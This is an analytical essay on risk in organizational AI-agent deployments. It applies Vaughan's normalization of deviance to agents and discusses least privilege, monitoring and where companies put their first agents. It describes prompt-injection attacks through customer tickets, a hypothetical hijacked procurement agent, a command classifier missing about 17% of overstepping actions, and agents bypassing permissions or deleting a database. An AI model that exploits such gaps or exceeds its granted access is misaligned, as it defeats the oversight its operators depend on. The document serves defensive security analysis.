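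Reports of an agent's failures could lose detail as they move up a company, even if everyone acts in good faith. The support team might know that the agent opened 40 customer records it didn't need last month, and have an explanation for each one. Their manager might hear that access errors are "within the expected range", and the executive deciding whether to give the agent a refund tool might hear only that the pilot is going well.

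### Foam strikes on *Columbia*

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew of seven on February 1, 2003. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, and hot gas entered the wing when the shuttle returned 16 days later. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) applies Vaughan's theory to the accident. The shuttle's design did not allow for any foam debris, just as it had not allowed for any gas on the rings. But foam probably came off on every mission, and one part of the tank lost large pieces on about 10% of the flights for which usable images exist.

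NASA came to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem to repair between flights. After *Challenger*, it had introduced the label "in-family" to separate familiar problems from new ones that needed more attention. Foam strikes were familiar, so they received less attention. When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers classified the loss as less serious than earlier ones from the same part of the tank. They first set the deadline for corrective action after the next launch, then postponed it until after *Columbia*'s flight.

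The two histories differ in some ways. The Board found no written record of growing alarm about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers had left. Some damage to the heat-protection tiles had also been normal from the start, and NASA budgeted for replacing them. There were also faults NASA didn't tolerate, and it stopped launches, sometimes for months, over wiring problems and cracked parts that could obviously destroy a shuttle.

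The problems NASA tolerated were ambiguous, and the damage they had done so far was cheap to repair. One manager remembered thinking that "we were just eroding rubber O-rings", and a foam strike meant replacing some tiles. NASA mistakenly inferred low danger from low repair costs. The owner of a non-critical system can easily make the same mistake, because a misplaced ticket wastes a few minutes whether the agent misread one word or followed a stranger's instructions.

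*Columbia* is not an independent test of the theory, because Vaughan joined the Board's staff and wrote part of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006). Her curriculum vitae lists the chapter that compares the two accidents. However, she recalls that her 1996 book ended by predicting another accident, which counts in her favor.

### Two other kinds of drift

People often confuse Vaughan's theory with other safety researchers' theories of how organizations slide toward accidents. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how workers and managers constantly adjust how they work to save money and effort. These adjustments move them toward the boundary of safe operation, and they may not know where it is until they cross it. Unlike Vaughan's theory, Rasmussen's doesn't require anyone to notice a warning sign and accept it.

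Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, uses the term "practical drift" to describe the gap between written procedures and everyday practice. He studied the 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Each unit had developed habits that made sense for its own work but assumed that the others were still following the original procedures.

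A support team that reads fewer logs every month because it is busy fits Rasmussen's description. If the security team still assumes that support reads all of them, the company also has the problem Snook describes. Vaughan's theory applies if the support team finds a bad entry, discusses it and decides that entries like it are fine.

### From shuttles to AI agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on language model output, especially in agents. He argues that models do not follow instructions consistently and are least reliable when an attacker is involved. He is most concerned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a customer's ticket.

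Rehberger observes that companies still let agents take consequential actions on the basis of such text. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies relax or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". He thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", recommended the post on December 10. Willison (2025) called it thought-provoking, but wondered whether anyone would care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm, which prompt injection had not yet caused. An AI security incident did draw attention in 2026, when Willison (2026) published a timeline of what he called OpenAI's "accidental attack" on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is only partial evidence on his question, because it was an accident by an AI developer rather than a malicious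 prompt injection.

Willison's own habits show how hard it is to tell a falling standard from trust based on experience. According to Personal Learnings' *Reading Room*, he wrote in May 2026 that he no longer reviewed every line of code his agents produced, even for software in live use, because the agents had become reliable. He compared this to relying on another team's software without reading it, and warned that the habit might be normalization of deviance. Agents had improved a great deal, so checking them less could be reasonable. To find out, someone would have to compare the number of errors he now misses with the number he would have accepted at the start.

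Rehberger's argument differs from Vaughan's. NASA's engineers saw damaged O-rings and decided that the damage was tolerable, whereas a company that has never noticed an attack has no damage to accept. It is inferring too much from not having noticed one. That is also a serious mistake, the same one as treating a pilot deployment without incidents as proof of safety, but better statistics and deliberate attacks in testing could correct it. Vaughan's theory fits better when researchers show a company a working injection, the company blocks that particular wording, and everyone then treats injections as a familiar nuisance.

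The comparison also assumes that companies had a standard to lower. NASA had a written design under which no gas reached the O-rings. Many companies may start using agents without deciding how many wrong actions they would tolerate, and Rehberger judges them by what security researchers know about language models. Such a company may be reckless without having become more reckless over time.

### How often drift ends in disaster

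Vaughan started from a disaster and worked backward, as accident investigators must. This method can show how tolerance led to a particular disaster, but not how often tolerance leads to one. Suppose 500 of 1,000 organizations tolerate growing damage, and five of them have a disaster, compared with one of the other 500. An investigator who studies all six disasters will find tolerance in five and may conclude that it is deadly. Tolerance did make disaster five times as likely, but 99% of the tolerant organizations had no disaster.

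An organization can tolerate a known problem for a long time before it causes an accident. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a report that Paté-Cornell gave NASA in December 1990, warning of serious problems with foam and weakly attached tiles. The report estimated the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA had roughly a 90% chance of flying 100 more missions without such a loss, and each safe return would have made the warning look more exaggerated.

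The theory can also explain too much after the fact. Damage that alternates with clean flights counts as a mixed signal, damage that appears once as a weak signal, and damage on every flight as a routine signal. Almost any record before an accident will fit one of these descriptions. The theory does rule out people continuing to work when a fault has a clear link to catastrophe, and NASA did stop work over its wiring. But to use the theory for prediction, someone would have to classify the signals before knowing the outcome.

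Later research has not filled this gap. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, gathered studies from high-risk industries. A qualitative review can identify conditions that recur across cases, but it doesn't measure how often drift ends in accidents. In describing a doctoral project on the energy industry, the University of Aberdeen says there is still too little research on how and why normalization develops there. This limited evidence justifies treating the theory as only a hypothesis for recent AI incidents, as *Deviant Machines* does.

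None of this refutes the narrower claim that accepting one failure makes it easier to accept a larger one. Researchers can test that claim without waiting for disasters, for example by running experiments on near misses or studying records of how often people switch on auto-approve.

### What would count as evidence in a company

Suppose the company writes down before the pilot that the ticket agent should never open a customer record it doesn't need. In the first month the agent opens three such records. The team finds that no customer complained and sets a new limit of five a month. Three months later the agent opens eight, and the team compares this with five instead of zero, calls it a modest overrun and raises the limit to ten. This would be a small example of the process Vaughan describes, even if everyone followed the review procedure.

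Other observations would point elsewhere:

| What the company's records show | How it bears on the theory |
|---|---|
| Reviewers compare each failure with the last one they accepted | Supports it |
| Reports to senior managers leave out failures that the team has accepted | Supports the part about structural secrecy |
| Staff express alarm in private messages but approve the next expansion | Supports it, and resembles Thiokol in 1985 |
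| After a harmless failure, the company restores the original limit and holds back new access until it knows the cause | Counts against it |
| The company relaxes a control only after a test that the agent could have failed | Counts against it, because the company has learned something |
| Staff skip required approvals and nobody has discussed it | Fits Snook's practical drift better |
| The agent had broad access from the first day | Says little either way, since no standard fell |

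Companies will often disagree about whether a change was learning or drift. GovTech's decision to let coding agents run some commands in a sandbox without approval could be either. If its staff first attacked the sandbox and would have kept the approvals if it had failed, they replaced one control with another. If they dropped the approvals mainly because the requests were tiresome and nothing had gone wrong, they lowered the standard. The resulting settings could be identical, so an outsider would need to know what GovTech tested and what result would have led it to keep the approvals.

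A fair test would also have to select companies before anyone knew which would have a serious incident, and include those whose agents never cause one. It would need records that companies may not keep. Vaughan could trace how the limit on acceptable erosion moved because NASA's engineers measured erosion to the thousandth of an inch and wrote down why they accepted it. If a support team decides in a two-minute conversation whether to accept an agent's error, nobody will be able to reconstruct what the team first considered unacceptable.

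## The case that access rights and monitoring matter more than culture

A security engineer would want to know what the agent was able to do when it went wrong and whether anyone could have stopped it, and might take little interest in what the support team said in that two-minute conversation. People who think this way see most agent failures as ordinary access-management failures, which engineers already know how to prevent. Many also think an organization can drop most step-by-step approvals without losing oversight, as long as someone can still step in.

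The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that agents face many of the same threats as any other IT system because they run on software and hardware, operate over networks and connect to other digital services. The agencies therefore want organizations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. Amazon similarly said of one of its own outages that any tool could have caused it.

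### The procurement agent

The agencies' clearest illustration is a hypothetical company that reviews its procurement agent's permissions only once, at deployment. The agent approves purchases and writes to vendors, and the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files to reduce friction. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The company is slow to notice because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do.

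The agencies recommend controls that bear on each weakness:

| Weakness | Recommended control | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access to finance, email and contracts | The narrowest possible privileges, with separate agents for separate functions | The attacker reaches vendor emails but not payments |
| One permission review, at deployment | A fresh authorization check for every request | Each false payment has to pass a check |
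| A minor tool with a path to the agent's privileges | A list of approved tools and versions, which the company verifies regularly | The company has a better chance of finding the altered tool |
| Payments that no person sees | Human approval before high-impact actions | Someone can question the payment |
| Logs that look legitimate | Several independent monitoring systems that check one another | The company may notice sooner |

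The agencies invented this case, so it explains how such an attack could work and gives no idea how often companies suffer one.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The company's first mistake was to ignore least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. They also wanted systems to check every access for authority, and were skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The procurement company relied on an earlier check in this way when it conducted only a single review.

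The attacker's method is to exploit a confused deputy, a program that has some authority and misuses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. Customers could name a file where the compiler should put debugging notes. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same system folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

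Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The same thing can happen when a company expands a successful pilot. Reading strangers' tickets is fairly safe while the ticket agent can only sort them. It becomes dangerous once the company adds a refund tool, even though the agent still reads tickets the same way.

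Hardy's solution was for the customer to hand over permission with the file, so that the compiler would write debugging notes with the customer's authority and statistics with its own. Language models cannot keep two such authorities apart as reliably. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no built-in way to distinguish instructions from data, because it only predicts the next piece of text. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. These failures therefore have a new cause, even if the best remedy is still to limit what the program can do.

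One such limit, which David C credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's information should have only that person's privileges. A stranger's message, however persuasive, could then not get the ticket agent to open another customer's record.

### Limits that work whatever the culture

The main attraction of hard technical limits, such as making an account tool read-only, is that they protect a company equally well whether its supervisors are careful or exhausted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues for such limits on the company's Claude models, and separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. According to Anthropic, safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows with the models' abilities and access. If, for example, harmful actions became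 ten times rarer but each did a hundred times more damage, the expected harm would still rise tenfold.

Anthropic puts most of its effort into limiting what an agent can reach, using sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls. If a password never enters the sandbox, no careless user, misbehaving model or attacker can leak it from there. Software that judges an agent's commands one by one offers a weaker guarantee. The classifier that does this for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its instructions.

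Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, estimated how much exposure narrower access could remove. The test used 600 tasks at an invented company, each labeled with the permissions it needed, and gave dangerous permissions more weight. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure created by granting every permission. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised this to 84.4%.

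The small model also withheld a permission that the task required in 21 of the 100 test tasks, and the 84.4% figure includes these mistakes as reductions in exposure. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should make this mistake in fewer than 10% of tasks.

### Why organizations grant too much

Least privilege has been standard advice for half a century, yet organizations rarely achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. These figures date from 2023 and 2022, so they mostly reflect habits from before companies adopted agents.

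Agents make the habit harder to break because people value them for handling varied work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to grant broad access at the start. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarize the open issues in one code repository. The agent needs two read-only tools for that repository, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. A narrower token would be safer, but the user might next ask the agent to repair a program, which requires write access. Someone would then have to change the token or approve more access, and users tend to approve broad increases so they can get on with their work.

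Limits also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

Too little access is also easier to notice than too much. An agent with too little access stops working and somebody complains the same day, while one with too much can still do its job. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a mistake that allows access may go unnoticed in normal use. An agent could sort tickets successfully for months without revealing that it had more access than it needed. A company that adjusts permissions only in response to complaints will therefore keep widening them, even if everyone involved is conscientious.

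Someone has to narrow the agent's access even when nobody is complaining and no deadline requires it. Whether anyone does this depends largely on safety culture. Technical limits let a company rely less on its supervisors' daily attention, but it still relies on the people who set and maintain those limits.

Engineers can reduce this dependence by making excess access expire. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent get wider access only through explicit authorization, instead of inheriting whatever the company granted at deployment. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time, which draws on a continuously refilling budget. In their example, read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3, and permission to change settings or other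 people's access 9.

The cost also rises as an agent approaches a forbidden combination of three things: input from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send information out. The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three that the agent has had since its session began. It is 1.5 for one and 3 for two, and the system refuses the third outright. The ticket agent, which many companies would call non-critical, has all three because it reads strangers' messages, opens customer records and sends replies. This system would block it unless its owner approved an exception or split the work between separate sessions.

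Nobody has yet shown how well this would work in practice. The owner would also have to review requests to expand the agent's permanent permissions, and Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can accumulate into excessive access. NASA's limit on O-ring damage moved in much the same way. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. Better safeguards may justify the change, but it shows that someone with authority can still decide to move a hard limit.

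### Oversight without approving every step

The argument for dropping most approvals comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt the agent more often. The paper concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". A supervisor who reads the ticket agent's activity feed and can pause it might provide better oversight than one who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day.

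Anthropic wants developers to monitor agents after release because pre-release tests cannot show how people will use them. It also recommends training models to recognize when they are unsure and ask for help. It says companies building products around agents should reliably show users what an agent is doing and give them a simple way to redirect it. Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring human approval of every action because it expects this to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends they focus instead on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

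Anthropic sells these agents and would benefit if regulators agreed. It also acknowledges that its evidence on interruptions comes overwhelmingly from software development, where people can test an agent's work before releasing it. Checking a legal or medical decision may take as much expertise as making it. Experienced users may also interrupt more often only because they give the agent harder tasks.

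People can also monitor actively and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which 36 participants overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In its account of containment, Anthropic concedes that relying on users to interrupt an agent is fallible, because they must be technical and attentive enough to notice when it goes off course. It expects supervision to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) links this difficulty to an older observation that people find it harder to intervene reliably as an automated system becomes more capable.

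Step-by-step approval has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove much, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. But if people have stopped reading the requests, their approvals don't provide any protection, even though the company may still count them as a control.

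### Actions that take seconds

Intervention works only if a person can notice a mistake, understand it and stop the agent before the harm is done. A user can realistically do this when an agent spends forty minutes rewriting a program and the old version can be restored, but it is much less realistic when an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, as one did in 2026. An email to a customer is also sent too quickly for anyone to stop it.

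Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to approve each one. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible, based on Claude's classification of nearly a million actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need approval for about eight, few enough for a person to read each one carefully. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval before high-impact actions, and say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions qualify. Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action, which is compatible with this recommendation. The approach relies on someone listing the dangerous actions correctly, and the company may not know that a routine-looking command can erase its backups.

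Even a short list of approvals can cause delays. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that bottlenecks give organizations a reason to reduce oversight, and recommends pausing only the work that depends on the pending action. The ticket agent could keep sorting other tickets while a refund waits for a supervisor's approval.

Designers can also make quick actions slower or reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where possible. The company could delay each of the ticket agent's emails by ten minutes and keep deleted records for thirty days. A supervisor would then have time to intervene if the supervisor or an automatic alert noticed the mistake. Neither measure would help if the agent revealed one customer's record to another in a live chat. To prevent that, the company would have to deny the agent access to the record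 beforehand.

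## Which systems organizations give to agents first

How much a company needs such limits depends partly on where it puts its first agents. If organizations start with minor systems, a forgotten permission may do little damage for a while. The available data mostly show where agents were working in 2025 and 2026, so they give only indirect evidence of where organizations started. They suggest that many agents work inside the company under supervision, but that many of these internal systems also hold sensitive data or can make extensive changes.

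### Where agents are at work

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online from May 4 to June 8, 2026, asking how far their organizations had progressed in using agents in each of 11 business functions (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). After McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of global GDP, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management (organizing and finding a company's own information), 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

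The first three are too close to rank. In a random sample of this size, a figure of 12% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, even before allowing for the weighting. The gap between IT and manufacturing is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that companies are avoiding dangerous machinery. McKinsey asked about a function only if the respondent's organization used AI there, then recalculated the result as a share of all respondents. A bank without a factory therefore counts as not scaling agents in manufacturing. Among respondents in advanced manufacturing, agents are most common in supply chains and in the production process itself.

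The survey also can't show which function got agents first. "Scaling" follows experimenting and piloting, so a company that tried an agent on its public website, gave up, and later succeeded with one in IT would appear only under IT. Large companies also strongly influence the results. Forty percent of respondents at organizations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling agents somewhere, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Before weighting, large companies therefore made up about half of those scaling agents but only about a third of all respondents.

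Anthropic analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file. Because the calls are records of what agents did, the analysis doesn't rely on managers' memories. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

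Coding could account for half of the calls even if far fewer than half of all agents write software. A coding agent may read and edit dozens of files for one job, while a scheduling agent might need only two or three calls. If a coding job took ten times as many calls as any other, coding could produce half of the calls with only one job in eleven. The sample also covers a single supplier whose models are popular with programmers.

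Even so, both sources put software and IT near the top, and McKinsey's figure for software may be too low. When McKinsey asked separately about coding agents, about two in ten respondents said their organizations were scaling them, twice the share that reported scaling agents in software engineering.

### Inside the company, a few steps at a time

The best evidence on why teams start where they do comes from interviews. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so many of the percentages describe far fewer systems than that:

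| Finding | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mainly serves employees | 52% | 35 of 67 |
| It mainly serves outside customers | 40% | 27 of 67 |
| It takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 41 of 60 |
| It retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | 20 of 29 |

The first figure is based on 67 systems, so even with random sampling it would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers found their first interviewees through their own professional network and recruited survey respondents mainly through events linked to Berkeley and through social media. They ask readers not to treat the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Teams whose agents never reached users are also missing from the main results.

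In the interviews, practitioners said they deployed agents internally first because errors there have milder consequences and colleagues can step in. This is the most direct support for the first link in the chain, although it comes from at most 20 teams describing their own decisions. Some of the caution may also have come from outside the team, as several teams said that connecting an agent to older systems, with their security and compliance rules, had limited what it could do or where they could use it.

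Most of the interviewed teams also kept the agent's work narrow. Sixteen of the 20 gave it a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it plan freely. Six gave it read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live systems and proposes a fix, which a human engineer must carry out. Three teams used a sandbox or simulated environment, including the only team that let its agent explore without a fixed plan. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as its user, but found that the agent could sometimes bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting settings.

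The teams adopted these limits mainly to keep the agent's output accurate, though security engineers also recommend limits of this kind. Pan and colleagues found that practitioners put output quality first and treated security as a result of restricted design. A team with that attitude might drop the read-only rule once the agent becomes accurate.

The tool calls in Anthropic's sample also appeared to be mostly supervised and low-stakes. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

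Claude assigned all of these labels. When Anthropic checked them by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it marked a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Anthropic also couldn't see whether a customer reviewed the work afterwards, or whether a call was real or part of a test.

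People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. A company that judges its supervision by how closely people watch simple tasks will overestimate how much supervision its agents receive overall.

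Anthropic also had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Nearly all the activity scored low for risk, but autonomy scores varied much more. Agents that triaged customer-service requests, as the ticket agent does, were among those scoring above 6 for autonomy.

### Minor to customers, powerful inside

No customer sees a mistake made inside the company. An employee who gets a wrong answer from the IT help-desk agent loses ten minutes asking again. But if the agent can reset passwords, the tool that resets an intern's password may also work on the finance director's. In that case, anyone who can trick the agent into using it can get into the finance system. By the earlier five-part test, this agent's task is minor, but its power to make changes and its connections to other systems are not.

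The practitioners' reason for starting internally therefore covers only some kinds of failure. It makes sense for wrong answers, which a colleague can spot and ignore, but not for attacks or destructive commands. Internal systems usually check each other's requests less strictly than requests from the public. A customer-facing agent that can only quote the returns policy might often embarrass the company but still be less dangerous than an internal agent.

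The Berkeley-led survey's small set of responses about data fits this concern. About 26 of 29 systems drew on databases, and 20 retrieved confidential or sensitive data. The sample is too small to show whether internal agents handle more sensitive data than external ones, but it does show that teams were not withholding such data until agents had proved reliable.

Code is a more extreme case because what a coding agent writes can later run with far more access than the agent had. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* describes a late 2025 survey of more than 500 technical leaders in the United States. Eighty-six percent said their organizations used coding agents for production code, meaning code in live use. Anthropic sells such agents and ran the survey with a research firm, so the sample may favor enthusiasts. Still, unless the figure is wildly wrong, organizations are using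 coding agents for more than experiments.

Tinkoff and colleagues also report that 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. If the replacement handles invoices, the finance department is using code written by an agent, even though no one decided to deploy an agent there.

A pilot with few participants can still affect many people. According to Anthropic, Doctolib, a European company whose software manages medical appointments and health records, tried Claude Code with 30 engineers before giving it to its whole development team. Starting with 30 engineers was cautious, but it did not limit how many patients a faulty change could affect. That depended on the software they were working on and the checks before release.

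Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions isn't conclusive either, because the analysis was done on each call in isolation. Editing a file is easy to undo, but if the edited program is deployed and deletes records, restoring the old file won't bring them back.

### Easy to check and quick to pay off

Companies may also have chosen software and IT for reasons that have little to do with safety. They may start where they can tell whether the agent did the job and where they will soon save money.

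McKinsey's survey favors this explanation. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that companies expand their use of AI most where their industry has the most to gain from it. Retail and consumer-goods companies, for example, most often use agents in marketing and sales. If companies were looking for the safest place to begin, carmakers would have little reason to choose production lines while clothing retailers chose advertising. However, McKinsey did not ask respondents why they chose a function, so the conclusion is its interpretation of the pattern.

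Ease of checking matters as well. Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which an agent's work can be checked quickly and automatically, by compiling the program and running its tests. Another of their teams built an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, and may learn of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late. Anthropic thinks the difficulty of checking could slow the growth of trust in agents in law, medicine and finance.

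For software, the two explanations partly coincide. A mistake that a test catches before release costs almost nothing, so easy checking is one way of making mistakes cheap. Other kinds of work help to separate them. The ratings in the two middle columns are rough judgments:

| Work | Are mistakes cheap? | Are they easy to catch? | Evidence of early use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding internal information | Usually | Only if the reader knows the subject | 11% of McKinsey's respondents are scaling agents here |
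| Writing software | Before release, yes | Often, with good tests | 10% in the same survey, and nearly half of Anthropic's tool calls |
| Customer service | Less often, since customers bear them | Partly, from complaints and reopened cases | 55% of the US technical leaders expected it to be among the areas that agents affect most |
| Insurance approvals | No | Slowly | One of the 20 interviewed teams, with a fixed sequence of steps and human review |

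Knowledge management is the best evidence for the view that companies start where mistakes do little harm, because its errors are fairly harmless and not especially easy to detect. Customer service is evidence against this view. Anthropic groups it with software, marketing and supply chains as "ideal proving grounds" because all four offer repetitive work, fast iteration and clear measures of performance, but does not list low stakes as a reason.

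Companies probably choose which function to give an agent based more on value and ease of checking than on concern about mistakes. That concern has more influence on how they set up the agent, which they limit to internal users, a few steps and read-only access. Both conclusions are inferences, since no survey has asked the same companies about both choices.

If a company first uses agents for code because tests catch most errors, its good record partly reflects the tests. When it moves on to supplier contracts, which have no comparable tests, that record is much weaker evidence of how many mistakes will get through. Anthropic's report recommends starting with research and reporting partly because such work builds "institutional comfort" before more sensitive uses. People who worry that standards will slip would object that a company can become comfortable with agents without getting better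 at catching their mistakes.

### A bank, a rental platform and a regulator

Organizations sometimes explain publicly why they gave agents a particular system first, a reason that surveys can't provide. Most of these accounts come from executives or press offices, so they are better evidence of what an organization did than of how well it went.

The US bank BNY first deployed agents in its core operations. By mid-2025 it had "digital employees", agents with their own logins that used the same applications as the staff. They repaired code and validated payment instructions. According to HR Grapevine (2025), an agent could find a flaw in a program, write the correction and submit it to a manager for approval. BNY assigned each copy of an agent to a single team so that none would have access to information across the company.

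Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that BNY first built a common AI platform and got its staff used to working with it, and only then launched autonomous agents, each with a defined scope, monitoring and a full audit trail. The payments agents take minutes instead of hours to find out why a transaction is stuck, which fits the idea that companies look for quick, measurable value. BNY seems to have managed the risk through preparation and narrow access, though payments are still important even when an agent is confined to the payments team.

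BNY expanded its use of agents within months. CIO Dive reports that the bank's chief executive counted more than 100 digital employees in late 2025 and still gave payment validation and code repair as examples of their work. The Asian Banker later reported that there were over 134, and that they also worked on trade settlement and data analysis. BNY also encouraged people outside engineering to build their own agents, according to its *AI In the Next Phase*. Other banks have been less willing to open up such tools. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported in November that Goldman Sachs had restricted two families of AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists.

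Airbnb, the home-rental platform, chose to start with high-stakes work. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told analysts that many online travel agencies had begun with AI search, while Airbnb began with customer service because it was the "hardest problem". He said the stakes are high, the system must not make things up, and customers with a problem need an answer very quickly, according to CX Dive. Entrepreneur reports that he called trip planning, where some competitors had started, "the lower stakes part of travel".

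Airbnb's assistant draws on tens of thousands of past conversations, handles requests such as canceling a reservation, and has to recognize when to pass a caller to a person. Fortune (2026) reports that by August 2026 it was resolving 45% of inquiries without a person, and that Airbnb planned to test AI search next. Airbnb was therefore moving from the riskier use to the less risky one, the reverse of the usual advice.

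Chesky was speaking to investors, who would probably rather hear that Airbnb had taken on the hardest problem than that support calls are expensive, though both could be true. The 45% figure counts inquiries that ended without a person, so it is a good measure of savings but not of how many guests got the right answer. If Chesky is right about the competitors, some travel companies started with lower-stakes uses, so Airbnb's example shows only that companies don't have to start there.

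The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began with an internal tool. In June 2025, after a pilot with scientific reviewers, it launched Elsa, which helps employees work with documents inside a secure government computing environment. The agency wanted its staff to work more efficiently. Its commissioner had set what he called "an aggressive timeline" for reaching the whole agency by June 30, and the rollout finished before that date.

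Elsa was an AI assistant at that stage. In December, when more than 70% of staff were already using it, the FDA made agents available to all its employees. It said the agents had built-in guidelines, including human oversight. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) lists tasks ranging from managing meetings to inspections and pre-market reviews, in which the agency assesses products before they go on sale. The same announcement could therefore cover an agent that books a room and one that helps assess a new product.

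The pilot group did some of the agency's most consequential work, so starting internally did not necessarily keep the stakes low. The FDA later released a fourth version of Elsa and merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform. The merger could make the agency's data easier to protect, because there are fewer systems to secure. It could also increase the damage from a badly chosen permission if agents can search the whole platform.

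The British government has planned more checkpoints, but its first agents are for citizens. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described a tender with "clear go/no-go gates" within and between stages, so that a weak pilot can end the project. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* set out a plan to use the agents in national services as soon as 2027. Anthropic, which supplies the model for an assistant on the government's website, says the assistant's first use is helping people find work and training. Bad career advice is less dangerous than a wrong payment, but the person who receives the advice may be unemployed and have no expert colleague to ask.

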